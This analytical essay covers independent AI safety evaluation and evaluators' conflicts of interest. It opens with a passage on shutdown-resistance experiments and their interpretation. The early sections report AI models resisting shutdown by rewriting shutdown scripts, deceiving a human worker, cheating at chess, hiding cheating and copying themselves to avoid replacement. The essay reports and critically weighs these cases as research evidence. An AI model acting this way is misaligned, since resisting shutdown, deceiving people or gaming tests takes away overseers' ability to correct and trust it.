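| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

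The researchers then examined Gemini's written reasoning. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, that reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game early may well assume that the real challenge is to get the key anyway.

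They concluded that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying switched on. They also saw a danger of accidents, because small differences in wording greatly changed the models' behavior and no developer can foresee every situation.

Google had an interest in this conclusion, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models that had resisted in Palisade's tests, but outsiders could check it. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, tried o4-mini 100 times with Palisade's prompts and 100 times with prompts modeled on Google's. The model resisted in about 15% of runs with Palisade's prompts (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%), compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own 1,000 runs. It never resisted with the prompts modeled on Google's, although zero out of 100 is still compatible with a true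 rate of about 3%.

Palisade also tested clearer instructions and found that clarity reduces resistance but "often does not eliminate it", as quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. Google's researchers tried some of Palisade's clearer prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than Google's.

Palisade's staff have since said that they never attributed the models' resistance to a survival drive, and that they and Nanda agree the models resist largely to finish the task. They add that anyone who searches long enough can find wording that removes a particular behavior, so one successful prompt doesn't explain why the behavior occurs.

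People disagree about how much this kind of resistance matters. One commenter on Google's post argued that it is exactly what theorists have long feared. Under a theory called instrumental convergence, an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. One of the Google researchers answered that a model that drops the behavior when told to is a dangerous tool, but less frightening than a model with lasting goals of its own. To him, the problem seemed very solvable if a sentence in the system prompt could make the model prioritize shutdown. The commenter doubted that developers could write such a sentence for every harmful action a capable model might find useful.

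In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in more varied settings. They inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work 63,000 times and gave the models a tool to check whether a request came from an authorized operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases across the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any set, at 11.7%, while Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol never exceeded 0.3%.

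In a separate run without the checking tool, Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks was 23% instead of 0%, and Qwen's was 47.5%. This supports the view that much resistance comes from confusion about what the model should do. But making a model more willing to stop can also make it obey fake shutdown requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid such requests in files, again without the tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32.

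There is also some support for Palisade's explanation. On the tasks taken from real developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, and some models explained that they were putting unfinished work first. However, not all the failures on these tasks were serious. In nearly a fifth of these failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

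### Where the mission mattered

Palisade's mission hardly mattered to the dispute over ambiguous instructions. To investigate it, Google's researchers needed Palisade's transcripts and a way to run the models. Changing the instructions would have had the same effect if a company selling AI agents had published the experiment. Others have since reproduced the behavior, so a reader who dismissed the study as propaganda would have missed a real finding.

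The mission is more relevant to what the transcripts can't show, such as why Palisade studied shutdown and what else it tried. A staff member recalled that the study grew out of a request in an internal memo for demonstrations of instrumental convergence, because people in Palisade's briefings found thought experiments about AI takeover unconvincing. The staff member said Palisade looks for behavior that current models can already show, that is relevant to how AI might take over, and that affects non-experts emotionally.

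One critic described this method as changing an experiment until it looks scary and then publishing it. The staff member replied that this was close but differed from the actual method in an important way. He said Palisade publishes what it finds interesting or surprising, and wants to do so even when a result seems to hurt its political agenda.

A colleague said the shutdown result had appeared in roughly the second thing they tried. The colleague also accepted that outsiders could not know this, and could reasonably doubt a striking demonstration without knowing how much searching had gone into it.

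### One alarming result out of ten

An invented example shows how much the searching can matter. Suppose a test design gives an alarming result 10% of the time if a model is safe and 50% of the time if it isn't. An alarming result then has a likelihood ratio of 5 (50% divided by 10%), which measures how strongly it favors the model being unsafe over its being safe. A ratio of 1 would mean the result favored neither.

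If an evaluator plans a single test in advance and gets an alarming result, readers should multiply their odds that the model is unsafe by 5. A reader who started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should move to about 56% (odds of 5 to 4).

Now suppose the evaluator tries ten independent designs and reports only that at least one result was alarming:

- A safe model passes all ten tests with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so it produces at least one alarm about 65% of the time.
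- An unsafe model passes all ten with a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.001, so it produces at least one alarm about 99.9% of the time.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.999 / 0.651, or about 1.5.

The same reader should raise their estimate only from 20% to 28%. But a reader who assumes that the evaluator ran a single planned test will raise it to 56%, even though the evaluator has said nothing false.

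Publishing all ten results repairs the loss, because a safe model produces one alarm in ten tests on average and an unsafe model produces five. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 5, and each uneventful test multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The combined ratio depends on the number of alarms:

| Alarms in ten tests | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 20% |
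|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 34% |
| 5 | 165 | 98% |

One alarm in ten is therefore strong evidence that the model is safe, and five in ten are strong evidence that it isn't. If an evaluator reported only "at least one" alarm, readers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

If Palisade's first attempt showed nothing and its second showed resistance, the ratio under these invented figures would be 0.56 × 5, or about 2.8. That is weaker evidence than one planned test would give, but clearly stronger than an undisclosed search through ten designs. Real designs usually resemble one another, so their results aren't independent, and nobody knows the true rates for safe and unsafe models. The same arithmetic applies across the field if ten evaluators each run one test and only those with alarming results publish.

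Selective publication does not weaken a claim that something is possible. One clear case proves that a model can disable a shutdown script, no matter how many other attempts showed nothing. In 2025 Palisade ran a Misalignment Bounty, which offered rewards for reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. It rewarded nine of 295 submissions. The winners are useful as examples of what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does. In its appeal, Palisade accepts that research on model behavior mostly produces "existence proofs," which reveal less than it would like about when and why models misbehave.

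### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) extends this kind of criticism to research on scheming in general, which it compares with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Its twelve authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which also helps fund METR, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the field.

A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers who had raised such animals like children took moments like this as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for the same from his own chimp, Nim, but when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right answers without noticing. The field lost its funding after he published.

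Summerfield and colleagues criticize the study of scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having unclear theory, and exaggerating its interpretations. Their best example of an anecdote is about GPT-4, which reportedly hired a worker online and falsely told the worker it was blind, so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat this story often leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and browsed the web for the model.

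They also criticize Palisade's chess study. They accept that o3 often cheated, trying to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but DeepSeek R1 did so in only 8%. Palisade also counted as hacks unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the opponent, though these could just as easily have been bad moves.

They object that the results of shutdown experiments seem alarming largely because of the cover story. If someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then mentions that another is better, the model may waver between the two, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down may be doing much the same thing. The comparison seems too generous to the models in one respect, because a model that rewrites a shutdown script has done more than waver. A developer would want to know about that whatever the cause.

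Summerfield and colleagues also write that most of these papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. They worry that sincere concern could lead such a group to overinterpret what it sees, much as psychotherapists may with a treatment they believe in.

Defenders of this research have several replies, some of which Summerfield and colleagues anticipate. One is that a single case is enough when the worst outcome is catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues answer that researchers still have to find out whether the behavior recurs, just as one wrong line call doesn't prove that a tennis player cheats. Another reply is that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, but Summerfield and colleagues argue that this encourages groupthink. Their objection seems right for estimating how often a model resists shutdown. But a government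 can reasonably take precautions on weaker evidence when failing to act would do more harm, as Heather Douglas's argument about inductive risk implies.

They concede that AI changes much faster than chimpanzees do, so waiting for every possible control may make a study useless, but they think the field has put too much emphasis on speed. Other defenders point out that researchers can't always predict what journalists will do with a finding. That defense is fair for the people who documented GPT-4's lie, but less so for an organization that seeks publicity.

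The complaint about anecdotes doesn't fit Palisade's full shutdown study very well, because the study compared instructions across 13 models with 1,000 runs per condition. In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed paper among the main studies they cited as evidence for scheming. Palisade's study has since appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Researchers also have evidence from outside deliberately staged scenarios. In 2026, for example, OpenAI agents spent days trying to hide their cheating. The criticism of how researchers interpret models' behavior has held up better, because Google's researchers and Palisade's staff needed further work to agree on what the models were probably doing.

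### How campaigners use the findings

Palisade Research's finding is useful to people who want to halt AI development because it suggests that switching off a misbehaving AI system may not be so easy, and the option of switching it off is an obvious objection to their case. Palisade helped Nate Soares prepare for interviews about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues for a halt. It also regularly advises the technology critic Tristan Harris, who is listed as a donor on its donation page.

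Campaigners sometimes claim more than the experiments show. The news summary *Palisade* names Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, among those who said the results might reflect emerging goals or a "survival drive". Palisade's staff deny having offered a survival drive as the explanation for their results. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a 2025 lecture by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it. Hinton concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down".

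Thorstad examines the step from these experiments to a catastrophe. He grants that some models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future models probably will too. The argument for catastrophic risk needs more, namely that models will resist when their actions would destroy humanity or its future. Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's study doesn't establish this:

- No model in the study was doing anything that would cause significant harm.
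- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the trouble came from one model out of 13, Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions eliminated the behavior in Google's tests.

The third reason applies only to runs in which the user's message told models to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. Biyani and colleagues' tests also weaken the second reason, since they found some resistance in very different tasks, although at much lower rates. The first reason is the strongest, and more experiments may never remove it, because nobody can run a test in which resistance would actually cause a catastrophe. Someone could still favor a halt as a precaution, but that case would rest on how bad the outcome could be, and Palisade's percentages would add little to it.

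### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

An experiment about climate scientists suggests that evaluators can campaign without losing much credibility. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,235 Americans, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Each person read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post attributed to him, as a coauthor explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

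Neither Wilson nor his colleagues lost credibility for five of the six statements the researchers tested, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, reports a caution against overly specific policy proposals. But Wilson lost no credibility for a similarly specific call to limit carbon dioxide from coal plants, so people may have reacted to the nuclear policy itself.

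The experiment had only about 200 people per statement, so it could easily have missed a small loss of trust. It also took place in 2014 and measured reactions to one post by a stranger, whereas Palisade repeatedly briefs some of the same officials and publicly asks for donations. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) that scientists shouldn't treat them as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

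Later online experiments on scientists' political posts have been less encouraging. When economists showed Americans invented profiles of academics, people rated the politically neutral ones most credible and trusted academics less the stronger their political posts were. Party politics may be more divisive than a warning about AI, because US voters don't yet divide neatly by party on AI. These experiments suggest that Palisade would risk more by appearing to side with a party than by calling for precautions.

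None of this research measures whether advocates' findings are accurate, and people may misjudge which campaigning scientists to trust. If evaluators usually lose little trust by advocating, one that lets its cause distort its results may not lose much either, unless someone can rerun its tests.

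## Rules for disclosing and limiting conflicts

Evaluators have four main remedies for a conflict of interest. They can disclose it so that readers can take it into account. They can recuse the person who has it from the affected work. They can prohibit the tie that causes it, as METR does with payment from AI companies. Or they can support an arrangement that separates the payer from the evaluator, such as a common fund.

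| Conflict | Disclosure | Recusal | Prohibition | Separate payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fee from the company | Warns readers | No help, because the whole organization depends on the fee | Works, if the evaluator can find other money | Works, if the company can't choose the evaluator |
| A staff member's shares or hopes of a job | Warns readers | Works, if a colleague can take over | Works for shares, hardly for hopes | No help |
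| The need for future access | Warns readers | No help | Would end inside evaluations | Little help, because the company still controls access |
| A donor's shares | Warns readers, if the evaluator knows about them | No help | Works, but costs the evaluator a donor | Works, if the new payer owns no such shares |
| A cause that the staff share | Warns readers | No help, because colleagues share it | Would exclude many experts | No help |

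Evaluators' rules rely heavily on disclosure because it takes little effort and applies to every kind of conflict. But disclosure doesn't change the evaluator's incentives, and readers may not know how to use the information. Someone who learns that a tester has a close friend at OpenAI can't tell whether a reported sabotage rate of 12% should be 13% or 30%. Disclosure is more useful when readers can also check the evidence, because knowing about the tie helps them decide where to look.

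Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, but that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding, which would separate the payer from the evaluator, would be better. Anthropic risks little by saying this while no such fund exists, though the company would then find it awkward to oppose one later.

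### METR's test for its own staff

Under METR's test, its staff have a conflict of interest if fully disclosing their ties would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust" in an assessment. Bak-Coleman extends this test to donors.

The test is better than a list of forbidden ties because it covers friendships and past jobs as easily as shares, and because it considers a team's conflicts together. If one team member used to work at Anthropic, another lives with an Anthropic employee, and a third hopes to work there, each tie might seem tolerable alone, but an outsider who saw all three could reasonably worry.

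The difficult word is "materially". Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's safeguards have a serious flaw. An evaluator without ties would find and report such a flaw 90% of the time, and would never report one that didn't exist. If that evaluator reports no flaw, the outsider's estimate should fall from 20% to 2.4%. Ties that make the evaluator less willing to see or report a flaw leave more doubt:

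| Chance that the evaluator reports a real flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 4.8% |
| 60% | 9.1% |

In the second row the remaining doubt has doubled, but the safeguards are still very probably sound. Whether that difference is material depends on how someone plans to use the report. Nobody knows the real percentages for any evaluator.

A more serious weakness is that METR imagines how an outsider would judge a tie instead of asking one. People who know their colleagues to be honest will tend to imagine an outsider who trusts those colleagues too, and the research on small gifts suggests that people may not notice influences on themselves. METR could reduce this problem by showing a few real outsiders a list of ties, with the names removed, and asking for their judgment.

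If an assessment fails the test, disclosure alone can't fix the problem, because publishing the details would lower the outsider's trust. METR would have to change who does the work, or accept that readers will believe the result less.

METR discloses some general ties. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a METR statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff. SE Gyges praises METR's candor but argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the legal rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

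Accountancy is a much larger profession, so an audit firm can replace a conflicted accountant far more easily than METR can replace one of the few people who understand how to test a model's monitoring. That is a good reason for METR not to copy the accountants' rules in full, but it doesn't apply to sharing a building with company staff, because METR could move out without losing any expertise.

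### What AEF-1 requires

Organizations that have to follow AEF-1 helped write it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed, and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, describes itself as a co-developer. Many professions write their own rules, but what such rules leave out deserves at least as much scrutiny as what they contain.

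The main conditions on conflicts and editorial freedom are:

- Control: the company whose system is under test must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Payment: no payment may depend on the results. An ordinary fee is acceptable. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing for other work, and states in each public report which of these applies.
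- Equity: an evaluator discloses relevant shareholdings. These include a stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator, and shares that belong to a staff member's spouse, partner or dependents.
- Employment: an evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation does so while they "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".
- Editorial freedom: the evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. A company can ask it to remove confidential information, but under SecureBio's version it has no authority to hide a poor result.
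- Policy: the evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it.

AEF-1 prohibits control and contingent pay, but handles equity and employment mainly through disclosure. It leaves many recusal decisions to each evaluator's own policy.

Transluce's staff wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to meet this condition. Transluce owns no shares in AI companies. At a minimum, it recuses anyone who works for the company under evaluation or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependent. It allows gifts that METR would refuse. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves.

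These figures matter for Transluce's current assessment of OpenAI, because more than five times as much of its revenue came from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, as from OpenAI's own. A reader might wonder whether Transluce would be a little harder on OpenAI as a result. The policy doesn't state how many people made the donations. Offending one donor would matter little if fifty Anthropic employees each gave a small part of the 32%, but it could hurt Transluce if one person gave most of it. Even so, Transluce discloses far more about this tie than most organizations would, and it commits to mentioning such funding alongside its results.

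Its definition of an employee, like METR's ban on employee donations, does not cover former employees who still own shares, so gifts from such former Anthropic employees would not count toward the 32%.

### Why disclosure can't fix a veto

An evaluator can promise editorial freedom in general and still agree to much worse terms for a particular job. In October 2026, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but none to its conclusions.

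The disclosure is honest and prominent, but readers can see it only because Anthropic let METR publish the review. Suppose a company vetoes the two harshest of ten reviews. The evaluator can truthfully state in each of the other eight that the company removed nothing, and someone who reads all eight will think the company is very tolerant of criticism. Readers would know that two reviews were missing only if the evaluator had announced each review when it began.

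Jurkovic and colleagues say they started work before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future. The terms for METR's November assessment of Anthropic were already better, because they allowed redactions only of non-public information.

### What the Forum asked of the companies

AEF-1 mostly tells evaluators how to behave. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter is addressed to the companies, and it covers several problems that evaluators can't solve by themselves. Besides its conditions on ownership, other business and payment, it asks companies to:

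- embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them reveal where they disagree with one another or with the company's employees
- let evaluators speak directly to the company's board and publish both findings and evidence, after a time-limited process for redactions
- protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits and the loss of funding
- give evaluators the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data

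Requiring several evaluators helps to limit conflicts of interest and to gather expertise. Two evaluators with different donors and different views about AI are unlikely to share every bias, so readers could take a disagreement between them as a sign that judgment had influenced the result. The benefit is smaller if both organizations come from the same small community, as many of the Forum's members do.

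The letter's limits on redaction might not have changed METR's November assessment. Under the letter, a company may remove material to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic could defend its redactions as protecting intellectual property and perhaps public safety. OpenAI's ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is harder to defend under the letter, because it applies even to results that would reveal nothing sensitive.

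The ban on "other significant commercial business" would affect companies that sell more than evaluations. Apollo might have to choose between assessing OpenAI and selling it monitoring software, and Accenture would have to show that it had no large consulting contracts with Anthropic. But the letter doesn't define "significant", and a company and its evaluator might well agree on a definition that suits them both.

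The signatories include leaders of organizations that hope to do this kind of work, such as Transluce and FAR.AI. Their organizations would benefit from better access and secure funding, so the letter's demands deserve careful examination. People with less obvious interest in the outcome also signed, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. According to Transluce, the letter has since passed 200 signatures, but it doesn't bind any company to the conditions.

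### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman published his first article on the Forum, people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1. He responded on December 3, 2026, with a second article, which argues that the standard is full of loopholes. He illustrates them with an invented brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator that depends on their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

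Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this. He seems to be right, because the brother doesn't work for the company during the evaluation, his sister is neither his spouse nor his dependent, and the money comes from a charity rather than from the company. But AEF-1 also contains a general requirement that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". All the brother's conflicts are relevant, so he would violate the standard if he didn't disclose them.

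This general requirement is the best reply to most of Bak-Coleman's objections, but it lets evaluators judge which conflicts are relevant. An evaluator can leave out a job offer and later explain that it didn't seem relevant. If asked directly about job offers, the evaluator has to mention it or lie. Specific questions also help honest people who would otherwise forget.

His complaint about length is less fair. He compares AEF-1, at roughly 19 pages, with the one-page conflict-of-interest policy of a committee of medical journal editors. But AEF-1 also covers access to models, control over analysis, the description of methods and the handling of sensitive information. Medical journals cover such matters in other documents. His observation that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI is a better criticism, because medicine has already made and corrected many of the mistakes that AI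 evaluators might make.

#### Past jobs and consulting

AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for a company and an evaluator at the same time. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred "within the 48 months prior to manuscript submission", and Bak-Coleman says every policy he has read has some rule like this.

He gives two examples of people such a rule would have covered. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. That report's AEF-1 checklist does not include his old job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health.

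Bak-Coleman's most convincing objection, and the easiest to fix, is that the two reports did not disclose these ties. Readers could reasonably have wanted to know about them, and one sentence in each report would have been enough. The ties are not evidence that either report's findings were distorted. Hewitt's work for OpenAI was on a different subject from the later report, and former employees can be a company's harshest critics.

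A 48-month rule would work better for disclosure than for recusal. In November 2026, the period would reach back to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Recusing everyone who had worked for the tested company since then would exclude nearly all the former employees who know how it trains its current models. Requiring recusal for the first year after someone leaves the company, and disclosure for the next three, would keep most of that knowledge available.

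#### Competitors

AEF-1's condition on control covers only control by the company under test. As Bak-Coleman points out, Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without violating this condition. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares that Anthropic held in it, as Goodfire would if Anthropic has kept its investment.

Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the treatment guidelines they write together. They count a panel member's tie to a company if the company makes something that "competes for use with a product addressed in the document". A member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. The AI Evaluator Forum could cover competitors too by adding "or its direct competitors" to its condition on control, as it already does in its question about employment.

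#### Relatives and friends

AEF-1's question about shares covers those held by spouses, partners and dependents, but not those held by parents, siblings or friends. Neither that question nor the one about employment would have covered the marriage between a lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in and a member of the OpenAI foundation's board, though the general requirement clearly covers it.

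The questions would be hard to extend to all friends. If 30 employees of an evaluator each listed ten acquaintances at AI companies, readers would get 300 entries and little idea of which ones mattered. A narrower question would be more useful, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation has a close personal relationship with someone who built, approved or defended what is being evaluated. For METR's review of a risk report, that would cover a friendship with someone who wrote the report but not one with an Anthropic salesperson.

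#### Future access

Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence an evaluator. No rule that binds only evaluators could, because the company decides whom to invite back. An evaluator can at least disclose whether it and the company are discussing another project, as Transluce has done with OpenAI.

The Forum's letter better addresses the risk of losing access over a harsh report, since ending access for that reason would be retaliation. But the specific protections it lists are against lawsuits and loss of funding, and a company can always give another reason for not renewing an agreement. A contract could protect evaluators more by guaranteeing access several years in advance. If OpenAI promised an evaluator four assessments over two years, whatever the findings, the first three reports would be much less risky for the evaluator than the last.

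#### Donors' shares

An evaluator can follow AEF-1 without revealing that its donors own shares in AI companies. Transluce goes further with a policy of publishing the percentages of its funding that come from current employees of AI companies, but this would not reveal funding from an outside investor in Anthropic such as Jaan Tallinn.

Evaluators may not know what all their donors own, and many small donors would object to being asked. But an evaluator could ask anyone who provides more than, say, 10% of its income whether they have a substantial stake in a company it evaluates. Most evaluators would have to ask only a few donors, and losing any of those donors would seriously harm the evaluator.

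### METR's Anthropic assessment and the job talks

The November assessment of Anthropic is a useful test of the checklist because METR refused payment, disclosed a great deal, and still had a conflict that the checklist doesn't cover. The table shows how well the assessment meets four of the conditions.

| Condition | METR's position | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Control | METR is a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic | It needs Anthropic's permission for any further work inside the company |
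| Payment | No fee, but free tokens for the work | The value to METR of being invited back |
| Employment | "No" to the question about simultaneous employment | One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job |
| Editorial freedom | METR wrote the assessment and could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The "No" to the employment question was accurate, since a person who is discussing a job with Anthropic doesn't yet work there. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the assessment, and Bak-Coleman, who presents the case as a loophole in use, links to those disclosures as his source. A reader who looked only at the answer to the employment question would have missed the talks. AEF-1's general requirement worked here, though it depended on METR to recognize that the talks were relevant.

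Disclosure may not have been enough. The project had the equivalent of only two and a half full-time staff, so one person could have done up to 40% of the work. Because much of the evidence was ambiguous or redacted, one evaluator's leaning could have mattered a good deal. But colleagues who had no such talks also worked on the assessment and could have challenged an odd interpretation.

Readers can't easily correct for the conflict either, because it isn't obvious which answer a job applicant would have thought Anthropic preferred. The assessment estimated a speed, and a high figure was both a warning about AI and good news for Anthropic's investors. If the assessment had been a simple pass or fail, readers could have assumed that someone who wanted a job at the company might lean toward a pass.

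Other evaluators' rules might not have required more. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company it is evaluating, and Transluce recuses anyone with a significant financial interest. A firm offer of a high salary and shares would probably count under both rules, but a friendly conversation about a possible job might not. Under METR's own test, many reasonable outsiders would probably trust the assessment somewhat less after learning about the talks, and less still if the person had a large part in the conclusions.

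The heart associations' rule suggests a sensible compromise in which the evaluator could have continued to analyze data and explain it to colleagues, but left the final estimate to people who weren't talking to Anthropic about jobs. METR would have kept the person's expertise and given readers less to worry about. The checklist could also ask whether anyone on the evaluation has worked for the company in the past 48 months or discussed future work with it. METR would then have had to answer "Yes" for this assessment and explain.

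### Rules from governments

The rules so far are voluntary. An evaluator that breaks AEF-1 may lose some of its reputation, but nobody can fine it or stop it from working. This is one of the main differences from established auditing, where an accountant who hides a disqualifying tie can lose the right to audit companies. That risk gives clients, investors and other accountants a reason to take the rules seriously. Brundage and colleagues write that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply, and that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether AI companies' safety claims are accurate.

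Evaluators can adopt some auditing methods without waiting for a law. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. For example, a company might claim that its monitoring would catch at least 95% of sabotage attempts. If the company and the evaluator agree on the claim and how to test it before the work starts, the evaluator has less freedom to pick the question with the most welcome answer. But the company still writes the claim, and could choose one it knows it can meet.

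Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge commits a company to little if the company can define "independent" for itself. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what qualifications and independence the EU should expect from outside evaluators of the models that pose the greatest risks.

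California has two relevant laws from 2026, SB 813 on independent verification organizations and AB 1405 on a registry of evaluators. A registry makes it easier to find out who is doing this work, but a list alone doesn't limit conflicts. It can limit them if evaluators have to meet conditions on payment, shares and past jobs to stay on it, and if the state checks their answers and removes those who give false ones. An officially recognized verification organization that charges the companies it verifies has the same reason to please them as any other paid evaluator.

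The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by outsiders the companies select. This is nearly true for unreleased models but overstated for public ones, which METR and others also test on their own initiative.

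Combining accreditation with funding would help enforce conflict rules. An evaluator that hid a job offer could lose both its accreditation and its funding, and the company under evaluation would no longer decide whether to pay it. The clearinghouse would also become very powerful. Its staff would need conflict rules at least as strict as those for evaluators, since many people qualified to run it would come from the same companies and charities.
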